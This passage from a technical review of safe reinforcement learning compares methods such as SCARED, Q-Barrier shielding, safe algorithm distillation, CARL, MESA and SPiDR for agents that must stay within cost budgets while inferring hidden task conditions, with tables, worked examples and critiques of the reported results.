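| Belief-based planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 10.0% |

Risk gating kept patients in range the longest, but it did not do best on the more urgent measure, time spent below 70. Adults spent 4.2% of the two weeks below that level, or about 14 hours, compared with 6 hours under Safe-PPO. Risk gating's lead over the conventional controller in time in range was also small compared with the differences between patients. Its clearest gain was in computation time, at 4.4 milliseconds per decision compared with 61.9 for the belief-based planner.

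Some of its safety came from hand-written rules. A rule-based teacher controlled early training, and fixed shields withheld insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling. The experiments varied the window, the risk threshold and the number of critics but did not measure how much these rules contributed.

In two Safety-Gym tasks, risk gating had average costs per episode of 37 and 106, compared with 110 and 278 for an unconstrained learner, and earned a little under half as much reward. It had the highest ratio of reward to cost of the methods tested, but that ratio is a poor measure of safety because it stays the same if an agent doubles both its reward and its collisions. CPO had lower costs than risk gating in both tasks but earned little reward. The results for the RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian baselines are identical in every column, so they are probably not independent comparisons.

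These experiments mainly concern a hidden state. The controller had already trained for a month on the patient it was treating, so the task was known. It could not observe how much of a meal the body had absorbed or how much insulin was still acting, both of which change within hours. Liu and colleagues accordingly assume in their theoretical analysis that the influence of old observations fades exponentially. For a new patient, a fixed trait such as insulin sensitivity would be part of a hidden task, and the clearest evidence about it might come from a meal several days earlier, far outside a 24-minute window.

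## Simulation experiments with agents that adapt from their interaction history

ISDAC and Adaptive Shielding each use one component to estimate the task and others to choose actions. In-context reinforcement learning does both with a single neural network. The network receives the agent's past states, actions, rewards and costs, often from several episodes, and outputs the next action. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the agent can adapt to a new task only through this growing history, called the context.

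### How a network with fixed weights infers its task

Suppose the warehouse robot taps its brakes, slips, and later approaches a shelf. When the network chooses a speed, its input includes the earlier slip. If the network was trained on many wet and dry floors, training strengthened the response of slowing down after a slip because it led to fewer collisions. The robot now drives more slowly on this floor, although the network doesn't explicitly store a probability that the floor is wet.

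Adapting from the interaction history can in principle work as well as keeping an explicit belief about the hidden task, because Bayes' rule computes that belief from the same history. A network that used its history as well as possible, on average across the training tasks, would act as if it held a belief whose prior was the training distribution. Real networks only approximate this, and a designer can't simply read off the belief to check it. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common hypothesis that the network in effect runs its own learning algorithm as it processes the history.

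There are two main ways to train such a network. In reinforcement pretraining, it trains on many tasks by trial and error. In algorithm distillation, it learns to imitate the recorded histories of another learner.

### SCARED: a cost limit for every episode

Moeini and colleagues use reinforcement pretraining in their method, SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual). The agent spends $K$ episodes in the same unknown task. If $G(\tau_k)$ is the total reward in episode $k$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ the total cost, the objective is

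$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $\delta$ is the cost budget. This is the usual limit on expected cost, but it applies to each episode separately. A dangerous first episode therefore can't be offset by harmless later ones, as it could under the bound of Kalagarla and colleagues.

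A standard Lagrangian method would need a separate multiplier for each episode. That requires fixing the number of episodes in advance, and if some training runs are shorter, the later multipliers receive fewer updates, which makes training unstable. A single multiplier on the summed costs would bring back the offsetting. With a budget of 5, episodes that cost 9, 3 and 3 differ from it by 4, −2 and −2, which add up to zero. SCARED uses one multiplier but counts only the excesses:

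$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\big).$$

In the example, the penalty is $4\lambda$. The multiplier then rises in proportion to the worst episode's excess, which is also 4 here, and falls only when every episode is below the budget.

Moeini and colleagues prove that if this procedure converges to a policy, that policy satisfies the constraint and earns the highest reward the constraint allows, but they do not prove that the procedure converges. The trained network also has to act in tasks it was not trained on, and the proof does not bound the error this causes.

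The network takes the remaining budget as an input. The budget starts at $\delta$ in each episode and drops by each cost the agent incurs. Because training uses many budgets, an operator can choose one at test time without retraining.

### Tests outside the training distribution

In SafeDarkRoom, the agent moves on a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal and, for example, 25 hidden obstacles. It observes only its own position. Each step onto an obstacle adds a cost of 1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Two more tests, Point and Car, use simulated robots that cannot sense goals or hazards from a distance. The other two use the simulated runners HalfCheetah and Ant, with a hidden speed limit that varies between tasks.

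In the grid and navigation tests, the agent trains on layouts with most goals and obstacles near the centre, where it starts, and is tested on layouts with most of them near the edge. The probability of placing an object at distance $d$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and $e^{\alpha d}$ in testing. Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, but their experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$. By this formula, the goal on the grid is more than 3.2 cells from the centre in 28% of training tasks and 77% of test tasks, so the agent has some experience of distant goals before it is tested.

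This shift probably does the most harm in the first episode, when the agent has no history yet from which to correct its expectations. An agent that has learned to expect obstacles near the centre will be least careful near the edge, where most obstacles are in the test layouts.

SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five tests. Its highest episode cost stayed close to the chosen budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. The highest cost is useful evidence about early safety because it takes the first episode into account, which an average can hide. Larger budgets led to higher rewards. SafeMeta, the method of Xu and Zhu, got higher rewards in the speed tests as it adapted but did not reduce its violations. SafeMeta's guarantee does not cover updates based on estimated advantages.

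### A shield that compares predicted cost with the remaining budget

SCARED's network receives the remaining budget but may still choose an action that is likely to exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add an explicit check called Q-Barrier. An encoder turns the history and the current state into a vector, the latent state $Z$. Four critics use it to predict how much cost each action will lead to by the end of the episode, and the shield takes the highest prediction, $\hat Q_C^+(Z,a)$. If the remaining budget is $B$, the margin of action $a$ is

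$$b(a) = B - \hat Q_C^+(Z,a).$$

Because the prediction depends on the history, two robots in the same place with the same budget can have different margins.

The standard version of the shield multiplies the probability of each action with a negative margin by $e^{b(a)}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the policy chooses "fast" with probability 0.8 and "slow" with probability 0.2, their predicted costs are 5 and 2, and the remaining budget is 3. The margin of "fast" is 3 − 5 = −2, so the shield multiplies its probability by $e^{-2}$, which lowers it to 0.35 after rescaling. With a budget of 5, the shield would change nothing. A stricter version removes every action with a negative margin. If none remain, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. For robots with continuous actions, both versions choose among eight actions sampled from the policy.

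The implemented shield is more lenient than the formula. It compares the predicted cost with 1.25 times the remaining budget in the grid and speed tests, and with 1.5 times the remaining budget in the navigation tests.

Unlike ISDAC's safety critic, these critics can account for future evidence. Their training target uses the latent state computed from a history that includes the next observation, so they can learn that an observation makes later actions safer. If destruction has a cost of 1 and the policy makes the best use of each view, they could in principle predict a cost of 0.106 for probing at the junction and 0.5 for taking either road.

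Kwon and colleagues prove that the best margin at the next step is at least the chosen action's current margin minus two error terms, one for the critics and one for the prediction of the next latent state. This does not guarantee that the agent stays within its budget, because the errors may be large and the shield may choose an action with a negative margin. In a related check on test runs, the critics' prediction covered both the next cost and the following prediction in 72% of steps on the grid, 71% for HalfCheetah and about 90% in the other tests.

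### What the shield changed

The shield uses SCARED as its base policy, so the table compares the two directly. All figures are averages per episode.

| Test | Episodes included | Reward, SCARED | Reward, Q-Barrier | Cost, SCARED | Cost, Q-Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | All 50 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | All 10 | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | All 10 | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
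| Point | 3 to 15 | not given | not given | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| Car | 2 to 15 | not given | not given | 2.95 | 2.37 |

On the grid and with Ant, the agent received more reward and incurred less cost. With HalfCheetah, it became much more cautious and lost 39% of its reward. The model of the latent state was least accurate there, and in about a fifth of decisions with budget remaining, none of the eight sampled actions had a nonnegative margin.

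The improvement comes from both the shield and extra training that teaches the encoder to predict the next latent state, reward and cost. In a comparison on the grid, the full method had an average cost of 0.92, compared with 1.66 for SCARED. The cost was 2.00 with the extra training but no shield, and 1.75 with the shield but no extra training. The shield therefore depends on a good representation of the history.

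### Imitating a learner, including its mistakes

Algorithm distillation trains a network on records of another algorithm learning a task from scratch. At each step, the network receives the history so far and predicts the algorithm's next action. Since the algorithm improves during each record, the network should learn to improve too.

The records begin with the learner's worst behaviour, which is a drawback for safety. Safe AD, the safe version that Moeini and colleagues tested, imitates PPO-Lagrangian, which learns about cost by incurring it. For the navigation and speed tests, the records cover, by design, the range from high-cost exploration to nearly acceptable behaviour. The network also receives a target reward and a cost budget, which help it distinguish early from late behaviour.

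In the navigation tests, Safe AD's reward improved but its cost did not fall, and with Ant its cost rose over the episodes. With HalfCheetah, it never incurred any cost, but its reward was negative throughout, so it had failed to learn the task. The results therefore do not show that Safe AD simply repeats the learner's unsafe phase.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, replace these records with those of a hand-designed teacher. The teacher first searches for the hidden task and then exploits what it has found. On the grid, now 13 cells wide with 50 obstacles, it tries a new move with probability

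$$0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{B}{B_{\max}},$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget and $B_{\max} = 15$ is the largest one used. With the full budget it always tries a new move, and with a budget of 3 it does so 28% of the time. Otherwise it waits, although after two waits in a row it must try something. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. After finding the goal, it takes the shortest known path without observed costs.

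The teacher gets only the information the network will have at test time. If the teacher could observe the goal's location, it would go straight there, and the network could not learn how to search.

This makes the early phase more orderly but does not remove its violations. In the speed tests, the teacher raises its speed every 25 steps, as long as its budget allows, until it incurs a cost. It learns roughly where the limit lies from that first violation. Even the stronger of the teacher's two versions exceeded its budget in 5% to 13% of episodes, depending on the test. The weaker version, which produced half of the training records, did so in 5% to 33%.

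### A correction after each episode

Kwon and colleagues also add a correction called A-Lag. A separate output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and the agent multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}$. The multiplier starts at $\lambda_1 = 0$. After each episode, it changes to

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - B_0}{B_{\max}},$$

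within fixed bounds, where $B_0$ is the budget for each episode and $\eta$ a step size. On the grid, where $\eta = 1$, an episode that costs 8 with a budget of 5 raises the multiplier by 0.2. The first episode gets no protection from this rule, since its multiplier is always zero.

The table shows the effect of switching the multiplier on in the same trained network.

| Test | Cost, off | Cost, on | Episodes over budget, off | Episodes over budget, on |
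|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3.64 | 3.45 | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Point | 10.20 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car | 14.28 | 11.80 | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 3.89 | 3.59 | 18.2% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 3.54 | 4.08 | 21.0% | 18.4% |

The gains are mostly modest. With Ant, fewer episodes exceeded the budget, but the average cost rose because the remaining violations were larger. The multiplier responds to the previous episode's total cost and penalises only immediate cost, so it does not penalise an action for costs it causes several steps later.

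### How much cost arises before the agent knows its task

The three papers plot cost for each episode, but their tables and summary figures mostly show averages over many episodes. These averages can hide early violations, as with Adaptive Shielding. A-Lag's rate of 18.4% with Ant, over 10 episodes, could come from a robot that exceeds its budget in every first episode and in only 9% of the later ones. On the grid, the average covers 50 episodes, so the first episode has only a fiftieth of the weight.

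According to the descriptions of the curves, SCARED's cost falls as the history grows. With A-Lag, the share of episodes over budget and the average excess both drop after the first episode in every test. In the two speed tests, cost also drops sharply after the first episode. The network already adapts through its history, so this drop is not evidence that the multiplier works.

Q-Barrier is the clearest example of a bad start. Its cost was higher than SCARED's in the first two episodes of Point and the first episode of Car, which the table above leaves out. After that, its cost was 25% lower in Point and 20% lower in Car. Averaged over whole runs with different budgets, its cost was only 2.1% and 1.0% lower, so the early episodes offset nearly all of the later reductions.

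These figures allow a rough estimate of the early cost, assuming that both sets of averages describe comparable runs. In Car, the shielded robot's cost was about 0.58 lower per episode than SCARED's over the 14 episodes after the first, or 8.1 lower in total. Over the whole run, however, its total cost was lower by less than 1. Its first-episode cost must therefore have been nearly 8 higher than SCARED's, and more than three times its own average in later episodes. In Point, its combined cost for the first two episodes was about 12 higher than SCARED's.

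The training rule may encourage this pattern. The reward critics include reward from later episodes, while the cost critics count only cost from the current one. Finding the goal in the first episode helps the agent earn reward in all the later ones, so it has good reason to use much of its first cost budget on exploration. This can be sensible if the budget represents an acceptable amount of harm. The budget ranged from 10 to 50 in the navigation tests, so the high early cost may still have been within it.

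Later episodes are not always safer, either. Kwon and colleagues ran the shielded Point and Car robots for 100 episodes, although their training histories covered only about 20. Point's cost rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100, while its success rate fell from 64% to 34%. Car's success rate fell from 91% to 4% by episode 50. The network received only the latest 1,500 steps, as many as in training, so an overlong input was not the cause. The cause may be that training histories began with the agent's first search, which was no longer within the latest 1,500 steps in these later episodes.

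Ranking the three methods by their costs would be a mistake because the distillation experiments use a larger grid and different test tasks, and Kwon and colleagues do not compare their method with SCARED or Q-Barrier. Overlapping teams with the same two lead researchers developed all three methods and adapted the tests, so independent replication would be valuable.

### What a positive cost budget permits

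A budget of 10 on the grid lets the agent step onto obstacles 10 times per episode. The budget resets each episode, so the agent may do this 500 times over 50 episodes. Kwon and colleagues report a violation when an episode's cost exceeds its budget. An episode with 14 collisions and a budget of 15 therefore contains no violation, although the first collision would have violated a state-wise constraint.

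The methods also apply the budget differently. SCARED limits the expected cost of every episode. Q-Barrier's objective limits only the average cost over all episodes, so later episodes with low costs can offset a first episode with a high cost. A-Lag compares the actual cost of each episode with the budget, but only after the episode has ended.

Setting the budget to zero would express the stricter requirement, but these methods are least reliable there. Q-Barrier exceeded its average limit mainly at budgets near zero, where a small prediction error can cause a violation.

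No algorithm could solve this problem completely on the grid, because the agent learns where an obstacle is only by stepping onto it. If 25 obstacles were spread evenly over the grid, a path through four unexplored cells would avoid all of them only about one time in five. Standing still is safe wherever the obstacles are, but it never reaches the goal.

The speed tests are different because running slowly is safe in every task and still earns some reward, so an agent could avoid violations even in its first episode. But it has to risk exceeding the speed limit to find out whether it can run faster, because the cost signal doesn't indicate when the robot is getting close to the limit.

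## Experiments with policies made cautious before deployment

In the speed tests, running slowly was safe whatever the hidden limit was. Similarly, a designer can have the agent start with a policy that is safe in every plausible task. The agent then doesn't need to identify its task, but it earns less reward than it could if it knew the task.

### What caution costs

Suppose boxes sometimes fall into the aisle, so the warehouse robot must always be able to stop within 1 metre. Its highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2\mu g d}$ with $d = 1$ metre. If nobody has measured the friction coefficient $\mu$, a worst-case policy has to use the lowest plausible value. The table shows the result when the floor is actually dry, with $\mu = 0.6$, and reward is proportional to speed.

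| Lowest friction considered plausible | Speed (m/s) | Reward lost on the dry floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.43 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 2.80 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 1.98 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 59% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 71% |

The robot drives at 0.99 metres per second on every floor, even if only one floor in a thousand has a coefficient of 0.05. The loss lasts as long as the robot is in use. By contrast, a robot that drove at 1.40 metres per second for one minute while testing its brakes, and at 3.43 for the rest of an eight-hour shift, would lose only about 0.1%. An agent with many episodes can also recover some of the reward by mixing better candidates into its common safe policy.

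Designers therefore have a reason to keep the set of tasks small. *ZEST* (2026), a study of athletic robots trained in simulation, varies friction and mass only moderately because too much variation can make policies overly conservative or aggressive.

Moving slowly can also be unsafe. Suppose the dry warehouse has an automatic door that closes on any robot moving at less than 2 metres per second, and the wet warehouse doesn't. Safe speeds are then between 2 and 3.43 metres per second in the dry warehouse and at most 1.40 in the wet one. If the robot has to choose its speed before it knows which warehouse it is in, no speed is safe in both. More caution about the floor makes an accident at the door more likely. The robot needs evidence of which warehouse it is in, which it could get by testing its brakes well before the door.

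### Planning for bad outcomes

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to combine caution with learning in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. They compare the problem to driving an unfamiliar rental car. The driver starts slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how the car responds.

CARL trains several neural networks to predict outcomes in simulated environments that differ in some hidden property, such as the width of a car. The networks don't receive this property as an input, so the spread of their predictions reflects an agent's unavoidable uncertainty when it enters a new environment. There, CARL samples many sequences of actions, predicts a range of outcomes for each, and takes the first action of the best sequence.

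One version of CARL scores each sequence by the worst half of its predicted rewards, so it prefers a sequence that always earns 3 to one that earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The other version subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of a catastrophe, so it needs training data with catastrophic states labeled. Both versions retrain their networks as data arrive from the new environment, so the predictions narrow and the agent becomes less cautious.

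Zhang and colleagues tested CARL in four simulated settings, mostly outside the training range. In the driving task, cars were 0.05 to 0.10 wide during training and up to 0.20 wide in the tests. At 0.20, only the version with the catastrophe penalty managed to turn the corner, while the other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. In a task where a simulated robot hand rotates two balls, this version dropped the balls less often at all six ball sizes than the same planner did without caution.

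The results depended on what the planner was cautious about. For a HalfCheetah robot with a disabled front foot, the version with the catastrophe penalty reached a reward of about 1,400 and had the fewest catastrophes. The same planner without caution reached nearly 1,200. The version that was cautious only about low rewards reached 750 and did not fully prevent the robot's head from hitting the ground.

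Caution also had limits in a balancing task where the poles were 0.4 to 0.8 units long in training. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in nearly every episode, and CARL mainly delayed the pole's fall. These results come with no guarantee, and CARL's predictions can be wrong wherever its training data is wrong.

### Learning from accidents that have already happened

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) transfers an estimate of risk instead of a model of the environment. The method can use recordings of past failures, such as accident logs from robots already in use.

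MESA first uses the MAML algorithm to train a safety critic on recordings from several training environments. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. MESA then adapts the critic with a much smaller set of recordings from the test environment. Finally, the agent learns its task in the test environment, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the estimated risk is above a threshold.

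In five simulated domains, MESA reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier methods while earning similar rewards. It helped most when a robot had lost power in one joint, because safe behaviour then differed greatly between environments. In two navigation tasks, where safe behaviour differed less, a critic trained on all the recordings together did almost as well. CARL had few violations in the two tests with disabled joints, but it also made little progress, so its low count is weak evidence that it could recognise danger.

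MESA's violation counts cover only the third phase. The recordings for the second phase came from a random policy that continued after each violation, and they contain many violations.

| Domain | Recorded steps in the test environment | Violations in the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | about 200 | 36 |
| Pole balancing | 1,000 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah, disabled joint | 40,000 | 2,400 |
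| Ant, disabled joint | 40,000 | 11,200 |

For HalfCheetah, a quarter of the recordings worked almost as well as the full set, but an eighth did not. If violations were spread evenly, that quarter would contain about 600 of them. Needing that many is acceptable if the accidents have already happened or if a violation does little damage.

Later methods removed the need for such recordings in different ways. Xu and Zhu, for example, start from a common safe policy, so the agent does not have to begin by acting randomly.

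### Constraints that follow a changing task

CARL and MESA adapt to an environment that then stays the same. If the task changes, the agent may still follow constraints that suited the previous task. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated car that merges onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change.

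His method, LILAC+, predicts how these conditions will develop and tightens its constraints before they get worse. One set of rules adjusts quantities such as the gap to the car in front. Another compares the expected speed of change with the speed at which the agent has recently managed to adapt, and makes the car more careful if the ratio $\rho_t$ of the two is above 1. A third divides the remaining cost budget $B_t$ over the remaining $N_t$ steps. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the limit for the next step is

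$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R_t+\beta\max(0,\rho_t-1)},$$

where $R_t$ is the predicted risk and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. With a budget of 5 for 50 steps, the limit is 0.1 in calm conditions. If the denominator of the second fraction rises to 2, the limit falls to 0.05.

The table shows the averages over 30 runs under strong changes. A violation is a time step on which the car breaks a safety rule.

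| Constraints | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations but also sacrificed a third of the reward. Adaptive constraints removed about two thirds of the remaining violations and sacrificed another 8% of the reward. The adaptive car kept slightly less clearance than the one with fixed constraints, so its lower violation count did not come simply from keeping further away from everything.

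However, the component that detects the current conditions reads them directly from the simulator, so the experiment tests how well the car responds to a changing task that it does not have to infer. A car that had to estimate traffic conditions from its sensors might tighten its constraints too late.

Tomashevskiy's safety argument has five conditions:

- the agent detects and predicts conditions accurately enough;
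- the constraints correctly describe what is safe in those conditions;
- the limit for each step is a valid share of the remaining budget;
- a permitted action or a workable fallback always exists;
- conditions change slowly enough for the predictions to remain useful.

If these conditions hold, the proof is short, because the filter allows only permitted actions to be executed. A hidden task makes the conditions hard to meet, especially the first two.

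### Turning disagreement into a cost

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies all its caution during training. Its policy has no data from the real environment before deployment. It chooses each action from the current state alone, so it cannot identify its task while acting.

The method builds on domain randomisation, the usual way to prepare a robot in simulation. The designer varies properties such as friction and mass at random and trains one policy on all the resulting tasks. If the constraint limits only the average cost over these tasks, the policy may be unsafe in a rare task.

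Every simulator may also share the same error. As and colleagues construct an example with two actions, either of which can lead to a state that brings both reward and cost forever. With one choice of numbers, the first action leads there with probability 0.55 in every simulator and 0.60 in reality. For the second action, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.55. If the cost limit corresponds to a probability of 0.55, the first action meets the limit in simulation and earns more reward, so domain randomisation chooses it. In reality the first action violates the limit, while the second would have met it.

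To deal with both problems, they bound the real cost of a policy $\pi$ by its simulated cost plus a term for the simulators' errors:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_z\big[C_z(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D(P_z,P_{\text{real}})(s,a)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a simulated task, and the inner average is over the states and actions the policy encounters in it. $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. $L$ is the fastest rate at which expected future cost changes with the state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average error of 1 centimetre per step counts about as much as a displacement of 1 metre.

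Nobody can calculate $D$ without data from the real environment. SPiDR therefore simulates each action in several tasks and measures how much the predicted next states disagree. It adds this to the cost of the step:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $v(s,a)$ is the sum of the variances of all components of the next state and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Any ordinary safe learning algorithm can then train a policy that keeps the total of $\tilde c$ within the limit.

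Suppose half the simulated warehouse floors are dry and half are wet. As before, a tenth of a second of braking slows the robot by 0.59 metres per second on a dry floor and 0.10 on a wet one, so the variance of the next speed is about 0.06. The variance is zero when the robot rolls steadily. Stopping on the wet floor takes about 20 braking steps from 2 metres per second and about 10 from 1 metre per second, so a robot travelling at the lower speed incurs half the penalty when it stops there.

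The penalty also falls on exactly the actions that would reveal the task. Braking is penalized because its result depends on the floor, which also makes it a useful probe. SPiDR's policy has no memory, so it loses nothing by avoiding probes. The SPiDR paper states that its results extend directly to policies with a memory. But if the penalty were still computed from all the simulated floors, such a policy would have less reason to test its brakes and would still be penalized for braking after it had identified the floor.

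### What the guarantee assumes

The main theorem states that if the penalty is large enough to cover the simulators' worst error, any solution of the penalised problem satisfies the usual CMDP limit on expected total cost in the real environment.

The theorem also assumes that a solution exists. A larger penalty rules out more policies, and at some point none may remain. The only options then, according to As and colleagues, are a better simulator or safe learning in the real environment. In the automatic door example, neither a higher penalty nor a more varied set of simulated floors would produce a safe speed.

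Expected future cost must also change gradually with the state. If a difference of a few centimetres determines whether the robot clears a shelf or hits it, both $L$ and the penalty that the proof requires are very large.

The most demanding assumption is that disagreement between simulators indicates their distance from reality. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this distance is at most the sum of a multiple of $v$, a multiple of $\varepsilon$, and terms that shrink as the number of simulated tasks grows. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real dynamics may be from the average of the simulated ones, and simulating more tasks from the same range does not reduce it. If every simulated floor has a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 0.7 and the real floor has 0.1, the simulators largely agree and the penalty is small, although all of them are badly wrong. *Probably Safe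 Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) also describes penalties based on disagreement as having guarantees only for the assumed set of tasks.

### Tests against unfamiliar simulators

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR by training it in one set of simulators and running it in another. They used six tasks, including walking, balancing and driving. The test simulators usually varied something that had stayed fixed in training, such as the length of a walking robot's torso. In the racing task, the test model included forces between tyres and ground that the training model left out.

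SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit in all six tasks, while domain randomisation and training on a single standard simulator exceeded it in all six. RAMU, an earlier method that optimises against unfavourable outcomes, performed about as well as SPiDR in the walking and balancing tasks. In the racing task, only SPiDR met the limit.

As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 in the racing task, but this extra variety alone did not stop domain randomisation from violating the limit. In a balancing task, one value of $\lambda$ kept SPiDR safe at every range of motor strength they tried, but somewhat reduced the reward.

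The extra computation was small. In the three tasks where the researchers varied the number of simulated predictions per step, eight were enough for safety, and using up to 32 barely increased training time. These results are favourable, but the researchers designed both sets of simulators, so the two sets differ only by the kinds of error they anticipated.

### Trials on two robots

Physical trials include errors that the experimenters did not choose, such as motor delays, worn parts and unexpected contact with the ground. As and colleagues ran SPiDR on a small remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten trials per policy.

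The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a marked area, and harder collisions incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands for speed and direction. It incurred a cost of 1 for every step on which a joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs may collide. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both robots. Domain randomisation stayed within it in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the real robots.

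Caution did not reduce reward on the car. The policy from domain randomisation often drove past the goal, whereas SPiDR's slower policy reached it. On the Go1, the two methods earned similar rewards. A simpler form of caution, training the car with a lower cost limit instead of a penalty, was less successful. The car's real costs fell but remained too high, even with a limit of zero in training.

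SPiDR completed all its Go1 trials without falling, while RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. This comparison favours SPiDR, because RAMU trained on only one standard simulator. As and colleagues suggest that RAMU might do better if combined with domain randomisation.

The researchers also used the real robots to choose $\lambda$. They started with a large value, which should be safe, and lowered it until the real cost was close to the limit. If the first value is large enough, the first run is safe without any real data, but the final policy has benefited from such data. Each lower value could also cause a violation. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* describes a similar problem with an earlier method for approving new policies, in which the chance of at least one unsafe deployment grows with the number of tests.

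### What a few trials cannot show

Domain randomisation passed in simulation and failed on both robots, and only physical trials could have revealed this. A single failure refutes a claim of safety, but a few successes provide little evidence about rare accidents. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true fall rate could still be as high as 45% after five trials without a fall, and 26% after ten. To show that falls happen in fewer than 1% of trials, a researcher would need 299 trials without one.

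Estimating a crash rate from repeated trials assumes that the trials are independent samples of the conditions in which the robot will work. Trials on one laboratory floor capture the chance events on that floor, but test only one friction coefficient. Suppose a policy is safe on 24 floors out of 25 and always crashes on the last. If the laboratory has one of the 24 safe floors, researchers would see no crashes in 10 trials or in 10,000. To measure safety under a hidden task, they have to vary the task itself, with different floors, loads and worn parts, and report the results for each.

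Field reports from deployed systems could provide this variety, but none of the studies discussed so far traces an accident in ordinary use to a misidentified task, so they don't show how often such accidents happen outside the laboratory. A crash on a wet floor would not prove that the robot misidentified its task, since it may have identified the floor correctly and braked badly, or failed to see a forklift. Investigators would need a record of what the robot inferred about its task and when, a measurement of the true conditions, and a test of whether the same robot would have avoided the crash if it had known those conditions.
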